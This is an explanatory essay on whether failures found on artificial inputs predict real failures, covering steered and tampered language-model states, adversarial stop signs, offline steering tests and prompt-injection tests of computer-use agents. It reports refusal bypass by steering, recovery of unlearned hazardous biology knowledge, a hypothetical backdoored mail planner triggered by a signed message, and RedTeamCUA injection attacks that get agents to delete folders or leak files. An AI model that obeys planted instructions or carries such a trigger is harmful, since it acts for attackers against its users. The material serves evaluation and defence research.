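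For a tester, this is a form of lifting. If a component fails on a genuine hidden state, she can recover the text that caused it. This works even if noise has moved each state, as long as it has moved by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates for that token. But SipIt can't recover a prompt for a hidden state that no prompt produces. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a strictly invertible function must also have an input for every output, and that language models are invertible only when the inputs are restricted to real ones.

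### Steered states match no prompt

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. The vector is often the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of prompts, such as harmful requests and harmless ones. Steering can make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that the model's safety training is fragile.

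Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, extend Nikolaou and colleagues' proof to show that steered states almost surely match no prompt. This holds whether the steering vector is random or a difference between averages. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states would almost surely diverge at the next.

They also tested three small models on 20 prompts, using half to steer the models away from refusals and half to steer them towards an "evil" personality. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered states but failed at the first token on every set of steered states. When they instead picked the nearest available token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave its unsteered answer to that prompt.

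The theorem has limited implications for safety because it holds for a steering vector of any size, including one so small that the model's answers stay the same. A test that labels every slightly perturbed state unreachable can't distinguish a rounding error from a large distortion. It would be more useful to know whether some prompt comes close to the steered states, which Mishra and colleagues leave open.

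A prompt may also cause the same behaviour as steering through quite different states. When Mishra and colleagues put 32 or 64 examples of a model answering harmful requests before a new harmful request, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its states moved further away from the steered ones.

They then compared steering with a simple attack that controls how the model's reply begins. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 3.8% of 572 harmful requests without an attack, 92.8% under the simple attack, and 99.0% under steering. The two attacks also had similar success rates on four of the other five standard models. Failure under steering was therefore a fairly good sign that a model also had an ordinary weakness.

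The exception was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened by latent adversarial training, which exposes a model to perturbed hidden states as it learns. It answered none of the requests without an attack or under the simple attack, but 91.0% under steering. Mishra and colleagues rightly say that success with steering doesn't imply success with prompts. But testing one simple attack isn't enough to show that no prompt works. They also judged the answers by looking for particular phrases, a crude measure.

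All of this assumes that *D* contains only text. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and add the vector. An attacker can then produce the steered state as easily as they can write a prompt, so the failure is reachable.

### Describing an input that nobody can produce

Researchers perturb hidden states because searching through prompts can miss failures that matter. Suppose the mail assistant's planner deletes the mailbox when a message carries a valid digital signature made with a particular secret key, and otherwise behaves well. Without the key, the tester can't compute a valid signature, so searching won't find the message. An attacker who has the key can send it at any time. The failure is reachable through *D* if *D* is what that attacker could supply, but the tester can't demonstrate it with a real input.

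She can still describe the input, as "a message whose signature is valid". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using such descriptions in what he called relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. In the relaxed version, the adversary may instead describe a class of inputs without producing any of them. This description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits it.

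Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, developed the idea in 2019 and split the judgement into two estimates. If α is the description, the risk is

P(*s* fits α) × P(the model misbehaves on *s*, given that *s* fits α),

where *s* is an input the model meets in use. The first term is a question about reachability. A description that no real input can satisfy gets a probability of zero and adds no risk, however badly the model would behave. The difficulty is estimating either term without an example to run. That requires looking inside the model, perhaps to find the part of its hidden state that records whether a signature is valid, and checking what the later layers do when it says "yes".

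Latent adversarial training is easier to carry out but gives up the description. For each training prompt *s*, the adversary looks for a perturbation δ of the hidden state, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the model's output as bad as possible. The developer then adjusts the model to reduce the damage:

minimise, over the model's weights, the average over *s* of max{loss(*f*(*g*(*s*) + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

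The adversary can follow gradients here because it changes numbers rather than choosing among discrete words. It might set the "valid signature" part of the state to "yes" without having the key, or find a combination of numbers that represents nothing. The limit ε keeps the state near a real one, but it doesn't estimate the first term in Hubinger's product, which is how likely any real input is to produce that state.

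Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, cite three studies from 2024 in which latent adversarial training improved defences against types of attack that the training hadn't included. The benefits of this kind of training may outweigh its drawbacks whether or not the perturbed states reveal failures that users could encounter.

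### Does tampering predict failures under ordinary prompts?

Che and colleagues tested that second question directly. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model. Two of the six perturb the model's internal numbers, either where the text first enters the model or at the fifth layer. The other four change its weights, by removing some or by fine-tuning (a little extra training).

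The table shows the accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the best version from each of the six methods that left the model fluent. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
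| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Tampering gives a safe estimate of the worst that prompts can do. On 64 of 65 models, the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. As a further check, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack whose details most of the researchers didn't know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

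But the estimate is very loose. In the table, tampering recovered between 31 and 47 percentage points, while prompts recovered between one and 14. For PB&J, the figures were 33 points and one point. A tester who treated each tampering result as a forecast would expect disaster from every model, including those that prompts barely affected. (Better prompts might narrow the gap, since the prompt attacks are also only searches.)

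The evidence is mixed on whether perturbing the internal numbers also predicts which models are weaker. Success at perturbing them correlated with success at prompt attacks across the 65 models. With the Institute's private attack, most of the correlations became weak, and the clear exceptions were removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. These two methods change the component itself instead of giving it an artificial input, so the evidence for perturbed hidden states is weaker than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. The 65 models also aren't independent cases, because they all come from one original model and mostly from eight training runs.

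Che and colleagues found that combining tampering with prompt attacks modestly improved their predictions of how well the most successful prompt attack would do. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 using prompt attacks alone to 0.83 when tampering was included. Tampering didn't consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack, which other prompt attacks already predicted well. In a smaller experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, they found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of their five prompt attacks, though nine models are too few to conclude much from.

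Tampering can still show that a model retains knowledge that prompt attacks don't elicit. After a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts, accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on harmless text can hardly have taught the model hazardous facts, so much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that the knowledge is gone, but it isn't evidence that a user can retrieve it with a prompt.

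### Pathways that real inputs leave dormant

A perturbed state might cause a failure by switching on part of a network that no real input uses. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, have argued about this because they use similar interventions. In activation patching, they run a network on one input but replace some of its internal numbers with the corresponding numbers from a run on a second input. If the output changes to match the second input, they conclude that those numbers carry the relevant information.

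Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead when the patch replaces only one direction in the space of hidden states. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*.

The first unit varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second unit is dormant because it is zero for every input, although a nonzero value would change the output. Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the value from the second run into the first along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The runs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but the patch splits the difference between both units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output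 is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for an input of 5, but here the change comes entirely from the second unit, which is zero on all real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody (the right answer is "Mary"). Patching one direction inside the eighth layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but replacing all the numbers at the same place increased it by 8%. If the model normally used this direction to track the names, replacing all the numbers should also have reduced the preference at least slightly. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

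Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last check also rejects good explanations. In the small network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input to the output. But that unit's direction also has a part that can't affect the output, and after removing that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2% of the time. Both objections seem fair, but neither explains why the single direction and the full replacement had opposite effects.

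In the small network, patching only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, so the accepted patch is also strictly unreachable. Yet the output of 5 is reachable whichever patch produces it, since anyone can enter 5. A dormant pathway means that the artificial test has given no reason to expect the behaviour from a real input, but it doesn't prove that the behaviour is a false alarm.

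Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention moved hidden states away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, but potentially serious if it activates a hidden pathway. In their worked example, a network puts a state in class A if any of three units is active. Adding the average difference between the classes, as in steering, moves two class B states into class A. One state activates a unit that real members of class A use, while the other activates a unit that is silent for every real state in the example.

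They suggest checking such cases by moving the artificial state to the nearest mixture of real class A states. The suspicious change then disappears, which they take to confirm that the hidden pathway caused it. But working through their numbers shows that the other change disappears too. Both artificial states move to the midpoint between the two real class A examples, and the network doesn't put that midpoint in class A. A mixture of real states may be just as artificial as the state it replaces, so this check can reject a change that used an ordinary pathway.

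Limiting the size of a perturbation doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an intervention can activate a dormant pathway without leaving the scale of natural states (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). In the copying network, for example, the misleading patch moves the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), half as far as the natural move to (5, 0, 5). Distance is still somewhat informative. In an artificial classification task, Grant and colleagues found that interventions further from the natural distribution worked less well on new classes, with distance accounting for 73% of the variation. They recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural states and trying it in several contexts, since a change that looks harmless in one may alter the answer in another.

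### What "approximately reachable" would have to mean

Strict reachability is too narrow for hidden states because it rejects almost all of them. A looser definition calls a failing state *u*′ approximately reachable if some deployed input *s* produces a state within a small distance ε of it. This closeness matters only if the failure also occurs at the state *s* produces. It did not in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, where the model behaved normally on the prompts nearest to the steered states.

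This condition can be made exact. Let *q* be a score that is positive when the component fails, and suppose *q*(*u*′) = *m*. If *q* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance in that region, then

*q*(*g*(*s*)) ≥ *m* − *L*ε.

The component therefore also fails on the real input whenever *L*ε is less than *m*. The more severe the failure, the further the artificial input can be from any real state and still count as evidence. In a large network, *L* is hard to calculate, and a guaranteed upper bound on it may be too large to be useful. If the tester can find the nearby input *s*, she should run it and see whether the component fails.

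When she can't find a real input that causes the failure, she needs to know how often similar failures have turned out to have one. Researchers could collect many failures on perturbed states, search hard for a real input that causes each one, and record how often they succeed for perturbations of different sizes, with and without dormant units. They could then estimate the probability that a real input can cause a new failure. Che and colleagues' study is the closest to this, but it compares whole models. It can suggest which model is more vulnerable, but not how likely it is that a prompt can produce a particular perturbed state.

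The nearby input also has to belong to *D*. If the closest prompt that makes the mail assistant's planner delete messages has the instruction in the user's own request, an attacker who can only send mail can't use it. The tester would have to look for a prompt with the instruction inside a search result.

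## Component errors in driving systems

Researchers can test a driving component alone and in the whole system under the same conditions, because a simulator can produce both the images a network receives and the car's response to its output. Two such comparisons had opposite results. In one, attacks that hid a stop sign from a detector never made the simulated car run the sign, so the component-level failures were false alarms. In the other, almost every failure found by testing a steering network alone was a true alarm, but those tests missed two thirds of the failures that occurred when the network drove.

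### Stop signs that the car still obeys

An attacker can print a pattern on a stop sign that makes an object detector miss it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested three such attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four detectors, in five combinations. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the road in nine distance bands between 45 and 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed. The simulator supplied correct detections, which the researchers deleted at random to match the miss rate measured at each distance.

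The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaged over the nine bands, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The attacks worked at long range but weakened as the car came closer. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames under the SIB attack. The car's tracker, which links detections in successive frames into one object, kept the sign in memory through the occasional miss. The tracker in Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, drops an object only after six misses in a row. If each frame has an independent 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.096^6, or less than one in a million.

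The random deletions probably made masking look more reliable than it is. They were independent from frame to frame, but consecutive frames of a real drive look nearly the same, so a detector that misses a sign once is likely to miss it again. Long runs of misses would therefore be more common in real drives than in the simulation.

The component-level figures also exaggerate the attacks' effect. The 71.2% figure is for the RP2 attack on YOLO v2, an old detector that couldn't find even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. Five of the nine distance bands lie beyond that point, and nearly every frame in them counts as a success for the attack. A clean sign would score 66.4% by the same measure. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

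This short range also matters for the driving result. Wang and colleagues counted only the speeds at which the car always stopped for a clean sign, and their later results leave out 30 and 35 mph for YOLO v2 and 35 mph for YOLO v3. So the absence of violations doesn't mean every detector was good enough for every speed.

### Attacks redesigned around braking

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks were made. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for signs of many sizes in the image, giving each size equal weight. But a car approaching at a steady speed doesn't see each size equally often. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image with width

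*s* = *fL*/*D*,

where *f* is the camera's focal length. The sign grows slowly when it is far away and quickly when it is near, so the number of frames in which it has roughly width *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². The new attacks used these weights. They also concentrated on the distances that matter for stopping, from the minimum braking distance out to the furthest point at which the detector can see a clean sign.

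The table compares the original and redesigned attacks. The columns for hidden frames show averages across all nine distance bands, and each violation rate comes from ten runs.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden, original | Frames hidden, redesigned | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
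| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The paper describes this as an increase of "around 70%", which must mean percentage points because every original rate was zero. The six redesigned rates average 71.7%. The 10% in the table needed an extra adjustment to the pattern; without it, that rate was zero and the average is exactly 70%. By contrast, the paper's 33% gain in hidden frames is a relative increase. The average rose by about 18 percentage points, from 55.2% to 73.5%.

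With a modest change at the component level, the car went from never running the stop sign to usually running it. The average share of frames in which the attack hid the sign wouldn't have predicted this. The original RP2 attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames and caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 hid it in 62.3% and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. The redesigned attack was better at hiding the sign while the car still had room to stop.

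The original printed signs could therefore fairly be called a false alarm in that simulated car. The detector's weakness was still real, because an attacker who knew the braking distance could exploit it. The attackers here also knew the detector's internal workings, which a real attacker might not.

Whether the original signs caused violations also depended on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. With hard braking, the original attack still caused no violations. With gentler braking, the car had to react further from the sign, where the attack worked better, and it ran the sign in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another. Averaged over all six combinations, the original attack succeeded 18% of the time and the redesigned one 98%. Softening the braking for passengers' comfort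 could therefore make the original attack cause violations even if the detector stayed the same.

In the pedestrian tests, a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs even without modification, and redesigning it raised this to about 82%. The published table has no results for an ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions may have had other causes. Still, an engineer who generalized from the stop-sign result and assumed that tracking would compensate for a detector's misses would have dismissed a serious warning.

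### Cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study with the same lead researcher, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the attacks work on cars that people can buy. They used four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They designed each attack on two publicly available detectors using RP2, SIB and FTE, printed the signs, and drove each car past them three times. Not every car recognises both stop signs and speed limits, so this gave 30 combinations of attack and target.

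Twenty-eight of the 30 failed every time, and the other two, both against the stop-sign recognition of one car (C2), succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on detectors the signs weren't designed for.

The researchers found a likely reason in how the cars store signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

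Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to notice a sign, and an attack succeeds on each with probability *x*. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed every time. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, they need to succeed only once. If the chances are independent, the probabilities are

hidden sign: *x*^*m*

invented sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*.

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but plants a false one 97% of the time. A component-level test would score both attacks at 50%. The memory that compensates for a missed sign also makes a planted sign worse, so component-level testing can underestimate a danger as well as overestimate it. When Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to SIB signs shown to unfamiliar detectors, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and planting succeeded 64.2% of the time.

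Memory can't fully explain the commercial results, though. C1, the only car without this memory, resisted all six attacks on it, while C2 had the memory and was the only car fooled. The attacks may not have worked on the manufacturers' detectors, in which case there was no component-level failure to mask. The researchers couldn't tell, because they saw only what appeared on the dashboard.

For the same reason, the tests don't show whether any car would have failed to brake. The researchers also ran them at 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop car park they used. At that speed a car spends seven times as long approaching a sign as it would at 35 mph, so it has many more chances to detect the sign. The attacks might work better at normal road speeds.

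### Steering errors that add up

The second comparison concerns networks that steer a car directly from camera images. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) studied three of these networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a 2016 competition run by the online school Udacity. They generated 90 driving scenarios that varied features such as the road, weather and traffic, and tested each network on all of them in two ways.

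In the offline test, the network received a prepared sequence of simulated images, and the researchers compared its steering angles with the correct ones. It failed if its average error was 2.5° or more. In the online test, it steered the simulated car, and each steering command changed the images it received next. It failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

Adding up the results for all three networks gives:

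| | Failed online | Passed online | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed offline | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| Passed offline | 150 | 44 | 194 |
| Total | 224 | 46 | 270 |

Only two of the 76 offline failures were false alarms. But the offline test missed 150 of the 224 scenarios in which the car left the safe part of its lane.

The offline alarms were correct 97% of the time, but this is partly because the networks drove so badly. Since 83% of all scenarios failed online, even random alarms would mostly have been true. Random alarms would still have produced about 13 false ones, more than the offline test did, so the test provided some information. Passing it was weak evidence of safety, because 77% of the scenarios that passed offline still failed online.

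In one of the missed scenarios, the steering error never reached 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers' calculation for setting the offline threshold helps explain this. At 30 km/h, a car heading 2.5° away from its lane drifts a metre off centre in 2.7 seconds. At 1°, the same drift still takes only about seven seconds. A steady steering error would also keep turning the car further off course, so the drift would speed up.

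Two steering networks can both have an average absolute error of 1° but drive differently, because this measure doesn't distinguish errors that cancel from errors that add up. If one network steers 1° too far left in one frame and 1° too far right in the next, the car wobbles around the right path. If the other always steers 1° too far left, the car leaves the lane.

The two false alarms had average errors of 2.6° and about 2.7°, just over the limit of 2.5°. In online testing, the car came within 5% of the failure threshold in both cases. Ul Haq and colleagues found that it stayed within the threshold only because the road was short and that it would have drifted further on a longer one, so the online tests were too short to reveal these failures.

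The exact counts depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. They report that halving the offline threshold changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements, and that offline testing remains the more optimistic. A stricter threshold would catch more of the 150 missed failures but would presumably also add false alarms.

The networks' age is a bigger concern. They date from 2016, and the competition's test video shows only sunny weather, whereas the scenarios include snow, rain and fog. When the researchers matched simulated drives to similar real ones, Chauffeur's average error was more than 2.5° higher on the simulated images in about a third of the pairs, and never that much lower. Errors would accumulate in the same way with a newer network, but it might fail much less often, so nobody should expect the figure of 150 missed failures out of 224 to hold today.

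Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for situations in which the offline test alone would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took around 350 hours, and searched for rules that predict when the two tests agree. No rule was right more than 71% of the time, and the rules differed between networks. On curved roads, Autumn's two results disagreed in about 95% of scenarios. Chauffeur's agreed slightly more often than not, because it steered so poorly on curves that the problem showed up in both tests.

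### Why the two results differ

Wang and colleagues began with attacks that made a stop-sign detector fail and measured how many also made the car fail. This let them find false alarms, but they weren't looking for failures that a component-level test misses. Ul Haq and colleagues tested every scenario on both the component alone and the full driving system, so they could count both false alarms and missed failures.

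Missed detections and steering errors also have different effects over time. A car needs to detect a stop sign only once, if it does so early enough, and every new frame gives the detector another chance. The detector feeds a tracker, so one good stretch of detections can make up for many misses. A steering network can't recover this way in these tests, because its output goes straight to the wheels and each error changes the position from which it has to steer next. Averaging over frames therefore overstates the danger from the detector and understates the danger from the steering network.

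The studies also chose their inputs differently. Ul Haq and colleagues chose road and weather conditions without trying to make any network fail, and the simulator produced every image, so all the inputs were reachable if *D* is the set of scenarios the simulator permits. The original stop-sign attackers searched for patterns that would fool a detector in as many frames as possible. Their search did not favour the distances at which the car has to decide whether to brake, so many of the resulting failures occurred at distances where they did no harm. The redesigned attacks focused on the distances that matter for braking, which eliminated most of the masking.

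Neither study shows how much of the contrast comes from the inputs and how much from the tracker. To separate them, someone would have to test a detector paired with a tracker in ordinary bad weather, and test a crafted attack on a network that steers the car directly. The pedestrian result suggests that a tracker alone doesn't make component-level failures safe to ignore.

### Why a recorded drive stops matching

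Companies have huge archives of recorded drives, and replaying one through a new network is much cheaper than building a simulated world. Replay stops working once the network steers differently from the recorded driver.

Let *x*ₜ be the car's position and speed at time step *t*, and let *s* be everything outside the car, such as the road and the weather. The network receives the image *u*ₜ = *g*(*s*, *x*ₜ), and its output moves the car to

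*x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *f*(*u*ₜ)),

where *F* stands for the car's controls and physics. A recording contains images only for the positions that the recorded car visited. Suppose the new network steers slightly to the left. On the road, the next image would show the lane from further left, and the network would either correct its course or drift further. In the replay, it receives the next recorded image, which shows the lane from the middle, as though it had made no mistake. Each error is measured from a position the car would no longer be in. ChatGPT replays have the same problem, but they stop after one reply, whereas a car produces several steering commands every second.

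Another mismatch arises because recorded road users do not react to the new network. If the network pulls out in front of another vehicle, that vehicle stays on its recorded path, although a real driver might brake or swerve. The replay may then miss a crash. It can also show a false crash if the network brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, because the recorded car behind does not slow down as a real driver would.

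### Closing part of the loop

Recent tests for driving software are designed to keep the realism of recorded drives while letting the car's decisions have some effect. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, compares how well several of them achieve this. NAVSIM v1 gives a planner one recorded moment and calculates where its plan for the next few seconds would take the car while the traffic follows its recorded path. The planner gets no feedback, so the survey classes this as open-loop testing with better scoring. Bench2Drive runs the planner continuously in a simulated world where other vehicles react. AlpaSim is also closed-loop and uses neural networks to generate more realistic camera images.

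NAVSIM v2 is in between. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which adds a second stage to the test. Before testing any planner, the researchers take a recorded scene and generate camera views from other places the car might have reached four seconds later, up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path and as far ahead or behind as hard acceleration or braking could have put it. In the first stage, the planner responds to the real images, and the researchers calculate where its plan would take the car. In the second, it responds to the generated views, and those closest to that position count most. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

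A planner that drifts half a metre to the left is tested mainly on views from that position. This checks whether it can recover, and no images have to be generated while it drives.

Cao and colleagues compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. The two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in those results, compared with about 70% for the best one-stage test. That is a useful gain, but the comparison leaves out two things that matter for component errors. The planners received correct information about the surrounding traffic instead of camera images, so the comparison doesn't show whether a vision network makes the same mistakes on generated views as on real ones. The closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds, so neither test would detect a small error that takes longer to become dangerous.

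*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is by a different group from the stop-sign researchers. It collects published scores for driving systems that other teams had tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. Across seven systems, this distance hardly predicted closed-loop performance in Bench2Drive. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in its table give −0.14. With so few systems, neither correlation can be distinguished from chance.

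NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Like the traditional measure, it uses one recorded moment, but it is based on whether the car would hit something, leave the road or make progress if it followed the planned path. This result supports scoring a component by the likely effect of its errors on the system when running the whole system is impractical.

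Good open-loop scores can still mislead. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems and came third overall in NAVSIM, but only fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise a car for driving too slowly. This is plausible but doubtful, because they also write that the version of the scoring they used reports slow driving separately. They suggest, without testing it, that small delays could compound over a long route, as a car misses one green light, falls behind and eventually runs out of time.

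### Simulators and industry practice

A closed-loop simulation can still give the wrong answer if the simulated world differs from the real one. In 2021, *Mind the Gap!* compared a 1:16-scale physical car with a detailed virtual copy. The steering networks gave statistically indistinguishable steering angles in both, but the cars followed different paths. Corrupted images, like those a poor camera might produce, caused more frequent and more severe failures in the physical car, while deliberate attacks were more successful in the simulator. A tester who relied on the simulator would therefore have raised false alarms about attacks and underestimated ordinary image problems. The small cars drove on a closed track without traffic, so the size of these differences may not carry over to full-size cars.

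Carmakers test driving systems in stages. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. Nearly all said they start with models of the software, then test the real software, real hardware, and finally whole vehicles. Early stages make it easier to find which part is at fault, and later ones show how the parts affect each other. The companies also return to earlier stages as the software changes. Several experts warned that a simulator good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and reflections affect perception, and its errors spread to the planner.

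Staged testing doesn't solve the problem of intermittent failures. One tester described critical ones that are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, even with suppliers and several teams working on them. None of the experts knew of an effective general solution, and they had no agreed standard for deciding when a car has passed enough tests.

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker. Many of the company's test scenarios still come from recorded drives that engineers can't fully modify, but it is moving towards closed-loop tests, in which the traffic reacts. When shown an attack that alters individual pixels across a video, the practitioners doubted that a real camera would ever capture such images. They took an adversarial T-shirt much more seriously because they had already seen ordinary clothing blend into the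 background and cause a system to miss a pedestrian.

The same practitioners wanted to know how to adapt unit testing to end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into a driving plan. Such a system may have no separate detector to test and no separate tracker to keep track of a sign. If so, it is more like the three steering networks than the car in the stop-sign experiment, and its developers have less reason to expect a later component to correct an error.

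## Agents tested from the middle of a task

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Like the steering networks, it runs in a closed loop. One of its main security problems is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, message or file to make an agent that reads them act for the attacker.

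To test whether an agent follows planted instructions, a tester first has to make sure the agent sees them. If the agent must find the page itself, one that is bad at browsing may never reach it. In early trials for *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o often couldn't find the page containing the planted instructions. The failed attacks showed that GPT-4o was bad at browsing, but not how it would treat hostile text. *RedTeamCUA* therefore uses a test that performs the first steps itself and hands over to the agent once the page is open.

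A test that starts midway through a task leaves out the upstream part of the system, *g*, and keeps everything after it. In the mail assistant, *g* was a search tool, and replacing the planner doesn't change it. But an agent's *g* includes the agent's own earlier decisions, so replacing the model can make a failure reachable even if the page and the attack stay the same.

### Fifty attacks from two starting points

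RedTeamCUA combines a virtual Ubuntu desktop with private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The user asks the agent for something ordinary, such as finding and following instructions for installing a program. The attacker can write only where other users of the site can, for example in a forum comment. The attacker's goals include deleting a folder, shutting down a service and obtaining a private file. Nine user tasks, 24 attacker goals and four variants of each pair give 864 cases.

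Liao and colleagues ran 50 of these cases from both starting points. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 100% of cases when it started midway and 50% when it started from the beginning. For Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, the rate was 46% from midway and 10% from the beginning. Operator has safety checks that pause it and ask the user to confirm, and these figures assume that the user then stops the attack. If the user approves everything, the rates are 94% and 42%.

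To see where the attacks failed, the researchers read the full runs, including those of newer agents they added in a later version of the paper. The table groups their categories.

| Agent | Never reached the page | Ignored or recognised the attack | Stopped by a check | Tried but didn't finish | Stopped suddenly | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 33 | 2 | 0 | 5 of 50 |
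| Operator without checks | 11 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 21 of 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet never reached the page in 15 of its 25 failed attacks. These failures were unreachable in those runs but may be reachable in others. For example, a user might open the page and then ask the agent to follow it, which would start the agent at the same point as the midway test.

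In another seven runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to carry out the attack but couldn't finish it, so its lack of skill masked the failure. In the remaining three, it saw the hostile text and ignored it, so there was no failure to mask, and these cases don't count as unreachable either. Their difference from the midway test could be due to chance, or the agent may have behaved differently because it reached that point with a history of its own earlier steps.

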